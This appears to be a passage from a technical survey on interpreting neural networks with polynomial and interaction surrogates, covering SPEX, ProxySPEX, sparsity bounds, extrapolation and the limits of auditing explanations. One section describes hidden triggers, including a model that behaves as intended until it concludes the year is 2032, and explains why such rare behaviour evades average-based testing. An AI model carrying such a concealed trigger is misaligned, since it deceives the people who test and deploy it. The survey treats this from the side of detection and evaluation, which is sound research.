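Fumagalli and colleagues show more generally that Shapley values depend only on the odd part of f, which changes sign when every present word is masked and every masked word is restored. Fourier terms of even degree therefore contribute nothing, which explains the zero Shapley values. Each term of odd degree contributes equally to the Shapley values of its words. If f is the product abc of three words, each word has a Shapley value of 2/3. Their Banzhaf values are all 0 because Banzhaf values depend only on terms of degree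 one.

The number of terms depends on how we code the bits. If a and b are ±1 bits, the single term ab becomes 1 − 2x − 2y + 4xy when we recode them as x and y, which are 1 for a present word and 0 for a masked one. In general, the product of n bits coded as ±1 is one term in that coding but 2ⁿ terms in the 0/1 coding. The reverse is true of a function that equals 1 when all n words are present and 0 otherwise. A claim that a model has few interactions is therefore incomplete unless it states the coding.

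### Finding a few terms among trillions

Fitting every possible interaction soon becomes impractical, because a text of 1,000 words has about 8.3 trillion groups of five words. Kang and colleagues instead assume that only a few terms of the Fourier expansion are large. Their method, SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer), finds those terms with techniques used to correct errors in digital messages.

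1. Run the model on a structured set of 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all 2ⁿ terms into 256 groups and gives the total of each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain at most one of them.
2. Choose some words and flip them in every mask, so that masked words become present and present words masked. Run the model again. The flip changes the sign of a term if the term contains an odd number of the chosen words. Repeating this with different choices gives each term a sequence of signs that identifies it.
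3. Work out which words belong to the large term from its signs. The choices of words in step 2 come from an error-correcting code, so this works even when smaller terms have corrupted some of the signs.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and look again, using three different groupings so that terms that share a group in one can separate in another.

SPEX needs about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of 1,000 words. Its error-correcting code corrects up to five errors, and each word in an interaction uses up one of them, so SPEX can find interactions of up to roughly five words. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the terms with large coefficients had fewer than five words. A higher limit would have needed more runs. The limit is therefore part of the reason that the results contain no larger interactions.

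They tested SPEX on three datasets. The first was 160 movie reviews, mostly from IMDb, which a version of the small language model DistilBERT classified as positive or negative. The others were DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from each. The parts were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table gives R² on random masks not used for fitting.

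| Task and length | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, degree 2 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | Not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | Not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | Not feasible | 0.63 |

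On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs about 20% better than methods that score each part of the input separately. For the longest reviews it used only 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every twelve words. The results for short HotpotQA inputs are the clearest evidence that interactions matter, since R² rises from 0.38 for a linear fit to 0.63 with pairs and 0.84 with Faith-Banzhaf of degree four. On DROP, however, SPEX left between a third and about half of the variance unexplained at every length. R² doesn't show whether the unexplained part comes from high-degree terms, many small terms or errors in the estimates.

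Estimated Shapley values did far worse than any method in the table, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. This is partly because Shapley weights make the fit favor versions of the input that are nearly complete or nearly empty, while the test used uniformly random masks, which hide about half the parts.

This choice of masks also matters for premise 3. A random mask leaves more than 200 words of a 300-word review less than once in 100 million draws. R² therefore measures how well the polynomial predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words replaced by placeholders, which people almost never write. The complete review is only one of 2³⁰⁰ versions, so a special response to it would affect the average as little as the one input on which OR differs from a constant.

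Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the right answer, "true", only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the problem's last sentence, which was surprising because that sentence warned that pulling the lever might cause strain, a reason not to pull it. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, so the scores had identified text that affected the model's answers.

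### Fewer runs with decision trees

ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, relies on another regularity, which is that large interactions tend to occur together with large interactions among subsets of the same words, much as in the staircase functions that SGD learns easily. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits the outputs with gradient-boosted trees, a sum of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX calculates the Fourier coefficients of this sum exactly and keeps the largest. On movie reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the complete set.

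To measure the regularity, Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from each of these two tasks and ran SPEX until its polynomial had an R² above 0.9. They listed the largest terms, removed one part at a time from each, and checked whether the resulting smaller term was also on the list. On average, it was on the list more than 80% of the time. This average includes single words, which can only raise it because their only smaller term is the constant. A stricter measure, which counts a term only if all its subsets are on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew longer, but Butler and colleagues still read it as strong support for the pattern.

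ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the model. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captioned images, because fitting the trees also takes time. The tests used DistilBERT for reviews of 256 to 512 words, Llama models for HotpotQA and DROP, and CLIP for images and captions from the MS-COCO collection. The paper's main text lists the Llama models at 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model used earlier with SPEX.

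The trees are less reliable when an interaction appears without the smaller terms that usually accompany it. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random products of five inputs each, with none of those smaller terms, and the trees fitted it poorly. If a language model contained such an isolated interaction, ProxySPEX could easily miss it.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that even a perfect calculation gives the interactions of the trees rather than those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can then estimate a correction from the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, and it can handle thousands of parts. But the correction becomes noisier as the number of parts and the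 size of the interactions grow. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, so the scores for long texts still describe the trees.

### Larger models and other parts

The R² figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from language models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model that answered the altered trolley problem wrongly 92.1% of the time. They found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle. This case study covered only one prompt and did not measure fit. In November 2026, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which Sanchez wrote with SPEX co-developer Yu, still described SPEX as tested on only a handful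 of datasets. It adds that combinations of words are hard for researchers to interpret.

The bits can also represent parts of the model. Butler and colleagues assigned a bit to each of 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and switched off random subsets of them. Heads chosen with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy on history questions than heads chosen with a linear fit. Interactions made up a larger share of the polynomial in the deeper layers.

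A linear fit may be enough for some purposes, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for solving math problems. A linear method that used 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads performed about as well as ProxySPEX, which used 500 runs to search 96. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues had used for a search of that size.

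### When interactions are provably sparse

These methods depend on sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are large. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that it follows from certain conditions on the model's outputs. They code bits as 0 and 1, so each interaction affects the output only when all its parts are present. Let ū(m) be the average output with m parts present, minus the output with every part masked. The conditions are:

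1. No interaction involves more than M parts.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. The average does not drop too steeply as parts are masked. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions among k parts with strength above a threshold τ is at most of order n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|). Here δ is a correction to the exponent, and η is the share of the k-part interactions' total strength that remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. Unless the cancellation is almost complete, this bound is usually far below C(n, k), the number of possible interactions among k parts.

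Ren and colleagues checked this on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They masked only ten chosen words in each sentence, so there were 1,024 possible interactions. On average, about 30 to 50 of these were larger than 5% of the largest one, while the theorem's upper bound was roughly 180 to 290. The values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5.

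The proof supports premise 1 less than its conclusion suggests, because the first condition already assumes a limit on degree. In the experiments M was 9, so with ten words the condition excluded only the interaction among all ten. The measurements are better evidence for low degree, since interactions among many words were usually close to zero in all three models. The second condition failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences. These sentences also had few large interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

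Counting large interactions also doesn't measure how well they predict the output, because more than 900 small interactions, each just under 5% of the largest, could together outweigh the large ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tests this by comparing language models' outputs on all masked versions of an input with predictions from only the largest interactions. The top 3% to 5% were enough for a close match. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) likewise finds that a small set of strong interactions dominates.

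Ren and colleagues list several cases where sparsity fails, including parity, periodic functions and outputs with random noise. Sparsity also fails for a large OR, as when a model recognizes the sky if any one of many patches is blue. In their coding, this requires an interaction for every combination of those patches. They propose treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it before counting the remaining interactions. That is reasonable, but the explanation then no longer consists only of short polynomials in the original bits.

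Interactions can also be sparse without being low-order. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), from the same research group, extracted interactions between stones from KataGo, a Go program. Only a few interactions had large effects, but most of those involved many stones. One combination of eight stones found on one board did not carry over to another.

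## Accuracy on average and behaviour on rare or new inputs

Premise 3 requires the polynomial to be accurate on the inputs that matter. Nearly all the measurements so far are averages, such as the R² of SPEX over random masks or of Belrose and Rigg's quadratics over samples from a mixture of Gaussians. A polynomial can be almost perfect on average and still be badly wrong on a few inputs, and the average does not measure accuracy on inputs it leaves out.

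### A trigger made of thirty bits

Suppose a model takes a few hundred bits, each 0 or 1, and computes

f(x) = p(x) + 10 · x₁x₂⋯x₃₀

where p is a cubic with variance one. The product is 1 when the first thirty bits are all on, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore equals p except on those inputs, where its output is higher by ten times p's standard deviation.

All thirty bits are on in about one of every 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) random inputs. The mean-squared error of p is therefore 100/2³⁰, about one ten-millionth, and its R² is 0.9999999. A test on a million random inputs would have about a 0.1% chance of including the exception. A tester would need about 744 million inputs for an even chance.

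Choosing the cubic with the lowest average error doesn't help, because it adds to p only the product's Fourier terms of degree three or less. There are 4,526 of these terms, each with a coefficient of 10/2³⁰, so when all thirty bits are on, the cubic adds 0.00004 where the model adds 10. Computing the polynomial from the weights wouldn't help either if the aim is still to minimize average error. The OR function showed the same gap between average and worst-case error, but its R² of 0 made the poor fit visible, whereas here the rest of the model varies enough to keep R² high.

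How much this matters depends on the inputs the model will receive. If a new distribution makes no input more than c times as likely as before, the mean-squared error grows at most c-fold. Likewise, the error within a subgroup that makes up a share s of the inputs is at most 1/s times the overall error. If a quadratic has an R² of 0.98, its mean-squared error is at most 4% of the total variance in any half of the inputs, but could be as much as twice the total variance in a subgroup of 1%.

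Now suppose that each of the thirty bits is on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Inputs with all thirty on become about 46 million (1.8³⁰) times as likely. They make up 4% of the new inputs, and p's mean-squared error rises from one ten-millionth to 4.2.

### Behavior too rare to sample

Real triggers may be harder to recognize than thirty bits. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves as intended until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles to simulate 2032, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit.

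Rare behavior can also appear simply because a model is used more. A model that gives only safe answers in a small trial may still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this pattern to forecast the behavior for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. In the thirty-bit model they would have nothing to extrapolate from, because an input with twenty-nine bits on gives no more sign of the exception than an input with none.

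Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured the difficulty in transformers with one, two and four layers. They picked output tokens that a model produces on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and found the true frequencies by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The methods they compared could use only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

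One of the methods uses a linear approximation. It scores each possible input token by its average linear effect on the target output, samples inputs that contain more of the high-scoring tokens, and reweights the results to correct for the biased sampling. So a degree-one approximation can help find rare behavior that it can't represent. The method may fail if the behavior depends on an interaction between tokens, for example if the target appears only when the last two input tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a search that takes the whole input into account. Searching for inputs generally worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

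The problem remains open even for models this small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches often find no triggering input for the rarest targets and so return an estimate of zero. The best earlier activation-based method tends to overestimate instead. The paper's new method is often more accurate, but the overestimates are preferable when missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm.

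### Outside the fitted range

If the new inputs never occur in the distribution used for fitting, c is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. How large the error can then become depends on the polynomial's degree. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree ten stays between −1 and 1 for x between −1 and 1, but reaches about 42 at x = 1.1 and 7,563 at x = 1.5. No other polynomial of degree ten that stays within the same bounds on that interval can reach higher values at these points. At x = 1.5 the limit is 3.5 for a quadratic and 9 for a cubic, so a low degree is safer.

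The degree-14 polynomial approximation of the ReLU is off by at most 0.021 between −1 and 1, but the error grows quickly outside that range. For an input of 1.1 the polynomial gives 1.62 instead of 1.1, and for 1.5 it gives about 970 instead of 1.5.

The outputs of most networks grow far more slowly. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line it eventually becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this happens quickly in very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, with the slope approaching a constant with an error of order 1/t at distance t from the origin. In the paper's experiments, which included deeper networks of ordinary width, a straight line fitted to the predictions beyond the training data always had an R² above 0.99.

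In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. All of them fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network's output continued in a nearly straight line. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000. A sigmoid network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A quadratic fitted to any of these networks on the training range would be very close to x², so it would no longer match the network's output far outside that range.

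Some architectures keep their outputs bounded far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalization keeps the expected output over random starting weights bounded however far the input moves from the data. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with unlimited linear growth by noting that softmax and normalization keep the outputs or activations bounded, whereas a plain regression network has no such limit.

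A non-constant polynomial grows without limit in almost every direction, so it can't follow a bounded network far from the data. A polynomial of degree two or more can't follow a ReLU network there either, except in directions where its higher-degree terms vanish. Networks built from polynomial layers are an exception, but they can extrapolate poorly themselves. When Xu and colleagues trained networks with squaring activations to learn a quadratic, two-layer networks extrapolated well but four-layer networks did not, because the extra layers raised the degree.

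### Two correct fits to one model

Even among ordinary inputs, the best coefficients depend on which inputs we average over. For a ReLU unit with Gaussian input, the slope of the best linear approximation equals the fraction of inputs that activate the unit. If the input has variance 1, the slope is 0.16 when the mean is −1, 0.50 when it is 0 and 0.84 when it is 1. Analysts with data from these three populations would therefore report different effects for the same unit, each correct for its own population.

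The sign of an effect can also change with the inputs used for the fit. The best straight-line fit to x² has slope 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope −1 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0. The quadratics xy and q also differ in the effect of x when y is 0, because xy fits the small network max(0, x + y − 1) at the corners of the square and q fits it over the whole square.

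Buja, Berk and colleagues explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014) that this happens in linear regression whenever the true function is not linear, even if the data contain no noise. They add that the coefficients also vary between random samples of the same population, because each sample covers the curve slightly differently.

If the function is linear, a linear fit gives the same line on every population, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified if its coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs. This suggests an easy test for a polynomial surrogate, which is to fit it on two populations and compare the coefficients. If they differ by more than sampling error, the network is not a polynomial of that degree. Passing the test is weaker evidence that it is one, since the thirty-bit model would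 pass unless one of the populations contained the trigger.

We still can't tell from an exact polynomial how much its interactions matter. One example is the function x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the same mean.

| Mean of each input | Variance explained by separate effects | Variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
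| 3 | 95% | 5% |

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states the general condition that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) write the same function of two bits in four ways, with interaction terms that include an AND, an OR and an exclusive OR. The four versions make identical predictions but suggest contradictory explanations. They resolve this by assigning as much of the variance as possible to the variables' separate effects and calling only the rest an interaction. The resulting decomposition is unique only for a specified distribution of inputs.

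### Checking an explanation without seeing the model

A bank or an employer may explain each decision without revealing its model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data outsiders would need to check such explanations. They treat each explanation as a region around one input and a simple classifier that should agree with the model there. The auditor receives random inputs, which it can't choose, along with the model's decision and explanation for each, as it might if job applicants pooled their rejection letters.

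To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the region the explanation covers. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the auditor needs roughly 1/λ inputs for a fixed accuracy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this many are enough and that, in the worst case, many fewer are not.

The region an explanation covers can be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball is either wrong on at least a sixth of the data in that ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data. With twenty inputs, that is less than a billionth. The framework applies to LIME and gradient-based explanations but not to Shapley values, which don't come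 with a region.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) later sharpened this result. It studies how to predict the average label in the neighborhood of each input, which includes auditing explanations of the form "the model gives the same answer throughout this region". Its upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed nearly match. Both grow with how many inputs one can choose, under certain conditions on their labels, such that none lies in another's neighborhood. That number is large when there are many small, separate regions, which supports the earlier negative finding. The task can be impossible even for someone who knows the classifier exactly, because the averages also depend on how often each input occurs.

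An accurate local explanation may also reveal little about the model's behaviour on other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample more than the explained prediction alone does. A model's gradient at one input is not informative in this sense if we know only that the model is differentiable. It becomes informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small everywhere.

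Knowing that a model has low degree would help even more. For example, the derivatives of a cubic at a single point determine it everywhere. But this only works if the model is exactly a cubic, because a model that is close to a cubic on average can still differ from it by any amount on a rare input.

A single polynomial for the whole population is much easier to audit than thousands of local explanations, because it applies to every input. About 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, how often its output differs from the model's by more than a chosen tolerance. An auditor who can choose inputs can also check one local explanation by running the model on many inputs from the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access of some kind to audit local explanations. In *ExpProof* (2025), the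 company commits to its weights and proves cryptographically, without revealing them, that it ran LIME on that model as specified. This rules out invented explanations, but a correctly computed linear fit can still approximate the model poorly.

### What an average fit is good for

Some polynomial fits have predicted how a network responds to altered inputs. When Belrose and Rigg removed directions from images of digits, the network's accuracy fell at almost the same rate as that of its linear and quadratic approximations, although the network had never seen such images in training. However, removing a direction can only make an input smaller, so this doesn't test the large inputs where polynomials and networks diverge.

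For many purposes, only ordinary inputs matter. If a lender has a quadratic approximation of its network with a high R² on last year's applicants, it can use the quadratic to describe which factors moved scores most across that group and to estimate the average score of a similar group. It can also use the quadratic to find experiments to run on the network itself, where a wrong suggestion does little harm because the experiment will expose it.

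Other uses need more than high average accuracy. If the lender expands into a new region, somebody has to measure the error again and probably refit the coefficients. When an applicant disputes a decision, the lender can compare the polynomial's score with the network's, but agreement on that one case doesn't show that the coefficients describe what would have changed the outcome. An average over random inputs can't show that a network never behaves in a certain way, especially if people will be searching for inputs that trigger the behaviour. Showing this requires a bound on the error at every input, or a method for finding the trigger inside the network.

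## When an accurate polynomial counts as an explanation

Premise 4 is the step from "this polynomial predicts what the model does" to "this polynomial explains the model". People who ask for an explanation may want at least four different things: to predict the model's outputs, to have an account short enough to read, to learn something about the model beyond its prediction for one case, or to know the steps by which it gets from input to output. A polynomial can do one of these well and another badly. The degree-14 approximation to the ReLU, for example, predicts the unit's output accurately, but nobody could tell the unit's simple shape from the polynomial's coefficients.

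### How small an accurate explanation can be

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a small decision tree can reproduce a model's yes-or-no answers. Every question in the tree has to come from a fixed stock of simple ones, for example whether the input lies on a given side of a line. The tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with the model on a random input, and its size is its depth, the largest number of questions it asks about any one input. If the stock of questions is not too flexible (technically, if it has finite VC dimension), exactly one of the following is true of each model:

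1. For some distribution of inputs, trees can't get below a certain error, however deep they are.
2. Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no limit on their depth follows from the accuracy alone.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

A model that answers "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 can fall under any of these, depending on which questions are allowed and which inputs occur. If a tree can split the plane only along vertical lines, it must give the same answer to two points that lie one above the other. When one point is inside the circle, the other is outside, and each makes up half of the inputs, every such tree is wrong half the time.

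Trees that can use lines at any angle can be arbitrarily accurate, but the number of lines they need depends on how close the inputs lie to the circle. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, with both points at the same random angle, one at distance 1 − α from the center and the other at 1 + α. A tree can separate the two points only if one of its lines passes between them, and each line does this only for a narrow range of angles. To be wrong on at most 10% of inputs, a tree needs at least 126 different lines when α is 0.0001 and at least 1,257 when α is 0.000001, and the number grows without limit as α shrinks.

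In the third case, no inputs fall between the circle and a slightly larger one of radius 1.1. An octagon fits in this gap, so a tree that checks each input against the octagon's eight sides is always right, however the inputs are distributed outside the gap.

There are no intermediate cases where the depth has to grow slowly as the accuracy rises, because trees barely better than guessing can be combined into an accurate one. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d is right at least 51% of the time. By the minimax theorem from game theory, any finite set of inputs then has a weighted mixture of such trees in which at least 51% of the weight is right about each input. A limited number of trees drawn from this mixture still has a correct majority on every input in the set. Chaining them together gives one deeper tree that takes the majority vote and so makes no mistakes on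 the set. A large enough set can approximate any distribution, so higher accuracy requires a larger set but not a deeper tree.

The fixed depth can still be enormous. A tree can reproduce any ReLU classifier exactly by testing whether each hidden unit is on, one unit at a time, because once the states of the earlier units are known, the next unit's input is a linear function of the original inputs. This takes one test per hidden unit and one more for the output. So if the tests can check which side of a flat boundary an input lies on, every ReLU classifier falls under the third case, even one with a million units and a tree a million levels deep. Bressan and colleagues call such models "uniformly interpretable", but the term means only that the tree's size has a limit. The tree may also have to change with the distribution and the accuracy, as the coefficients of a fitted polynomial do.

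They extend the three cases to other measures of size, such as the number of gates in a circuit. The choice of questions matters more than the measure of size. If quadratic questions are allowed, the circle needs only one question, whether x² + y² is at most 1.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a function's size by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. This measure doesn't depend on whether the function is written as a tree or a polynomial. Rao proves that any explanation with clearly lower complexity than the model must differ from it on some input. If the two agreed everywhere, they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

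This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't limit how rare or how small the errors are. The cubic in the thirty-bit example is wrong on only one input in a billion. The obstacle also concerns the complexity of the learned function, not the number of weights. A one-line program can compute the same function as a network with 100,000 weights that always adds correctly modulo 113, so an exact explanation can be far smaller than the network.

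Rao also considers functions whose output changes at a rate of at most L. One can approximate such a function by cutting the input space into small cubes and recording one value for each. For n inputs and an error of δ, this takes on the order of (L/δ)ⁿ values. Rao concludes that the size of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the construction shows only that this many values are enough, and Rao's lower bound grows only in proportion to n.

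A counting argument shows that some functions need explanations whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n. With L = 1, we can divide each axis into ten equal parts and give a function either a bump of height 0.05 or a dip of depth 0.05 in each of the 10ⁿ cubes. Any two different functions built this way differ by 0.1 somewhere, so no explanation can have an error below 0.05 for both. Each of the 2^(10ⁿ) functions therefore needs its own explanation, and some of those explanations must be at least 10ⁿ bits long, which is ten billion bits for ten inputs.

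Some functions that change at a limited rate are as irregular as a random table. A linear function of n inputs also changes at a limited rate, but it needs only n + 1 coefficients. Whether a learned function has a small explanation therefore depends on which regularities it has.

### What sparsity and low rank save

Rao recommends selecting features and reducing the number of dimensions before explaining a model. If a function depends on only three of its 1,000 inputs, naming the three takes about 27 bits, and a grid over those three with ten divisions per axis has 1,000 cubes instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

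A polynomial with few terms is also small, whatever its degree. The trigger in the thirty-bit model has degree thirty, but it is a single term, and adding it to the cubic makes the description exact. A limit on degree would exclude the term a reader would most want to see. A low-degree polynomial can still be large when there are hundreds of inputs.

Low rank helps when there are many interactions but they follow a few patterns. A quadratic in 784 pixels that is a weighted sum of ten squared patterns takes 7,850 numbers to write down instead of 307,720. A weighted sum of ten cubed patterns also takes 7,850, although a general cubic has about 80 million coefficients. Pearce and colleagues found that a handful of patterns per digit was enough for their bilinear classifier, but that was a finding about one trained network. A quadratic with random coefficients doesn't reduce to a few patterns,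 so someone has to check each new network.

People can also get a simpler explanation by explaining a smoother function instead of the model itself. Gradient maps for image classifiers, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, often look grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace this to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks. Popular methods such as SmoothGrad produce cleaner maps by, in effect, replacing the network with a smoothed surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how much fine-grained variation each map contains, and call the difference in this amount between the network's map and the surrogate's the explanation gap. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the maps agree, since two different maps can be equally grainy, but a large gap is a sign that the surrogate's map may not faithfully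 explain the network.

They also trained networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU, which made the plain gradient maps simpler without any surrogate. Polynomial surrogates are very smooth, and they round off the corners of a ReLU network in the same way. Anyone who can retrain the model could avoid the problem by making the model itself closer to a polynomial, as Morala and colleagues did by constraining the network's weights.

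### What an explanation rules out

An explanation can be accurate and short and still tell its recipient nothing new. Günther and colleagues test whether an explanation narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample. In their test, the recipient already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions. Given the prediction and the explanation for one input, the recipient can rule out every function in the class that would have received a different prediction or explanation for that input.

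An explanation can rule out some functions and still fail the test. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero at one input rules out trees with a cut exactly through that point, but moving the cut slightly would give a tree that is not ruled out and makes the same predictions on the sample.

A gradient can fail to describe a model's overall behavior even when the model is nearly linear. The functions x and x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but at 0 their slopes are 1 and 11. Someone who knows only that the model is within 0.001 of some straight line can't use the slope at one point to predict the model's behavior elsewhere.

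The table gives the main results for four kinds of explanation, from the November 2026 version of Günther and colleagues' paper. SHAP values are a form of Shapley value that replaces missing inputs with values drawn from the data. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age over 30", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same answer as the case being explained. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different answer from that case.

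| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slope, or any polynomial | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes, or limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
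| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope together with the model's score at the counterfactual |

The failures have a common cause, which SHAP values illustrate. They depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. With continuous data, a random sample almost never contains such an input, so a deep enough tree can make any predictions on the sample and still have the same SHAP values. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, if the rules don't overlap).

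A lender could fix some of these explanations by adding a guarantee. Telling a rejected applicant that a particular different application would have succeeded reveals the outcome of only that application. If the lender also guarantees that no application closer to the applicant's own would have succeeded, the applicant learns the outcome for a whole region. Similarly, an anchor without exceptions is informative however deep the tree is.

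Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data, and they consider informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation. They conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if the model is already simple. This gives premise 1 a role it doesn't have in the original argument. If we knew that a model had a low degree and limited coefficients, its gradient would be informative. If the degree could be anything, the gradient would carry no information, because for any finite sample of values and any slope at the explained input, some polynomial matches both.

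A polynomial surrogate with a guaranteed uniform error passes this test because it rules out every function that differs from the polynomial by more than that error anywhere. If the model could be any continuous function, a surrogate with a reported R² of 0.98 fails for the same reason as an anchor with exceptions. A continuous function can take any values on a finite sample of inputs and differ from the polynomial only so close to those inputs that the average error hardly changes.

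The criterion seems too strict about average error, because it counts only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. If the mean-squared error is 0.0001, the surrogate is off by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of random inputs, which is worth knowing. Günther and colleagues suggest extending the criterion to high-probability arguments, at least for recipients who have seen many explanations.

### How far a local fit carries over

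Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) provide a guarantee of this probabilistic kind in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. They study explanation methods that fit a simple function around each input, using one fixed sample of real data, and ask whether these local functions also fit the model on inputs outside the sample. To measure the fit, they draw a real input, choose the local function fitted around some nearby point, and compare its output on the drawn input with the model's.

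Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the average squared error on new inputs is at most the average on the sample plus ρ times the complexity of the local functions. Complexity means how well these functions can fit random labels, and it typically shrinks like 1/√m for m sample points. The factor ρ measures how little the neighborhoods overlap. It is 1 when they all coincide and √m when they are all separate. In the second case, the added term doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the guarantee is useless.

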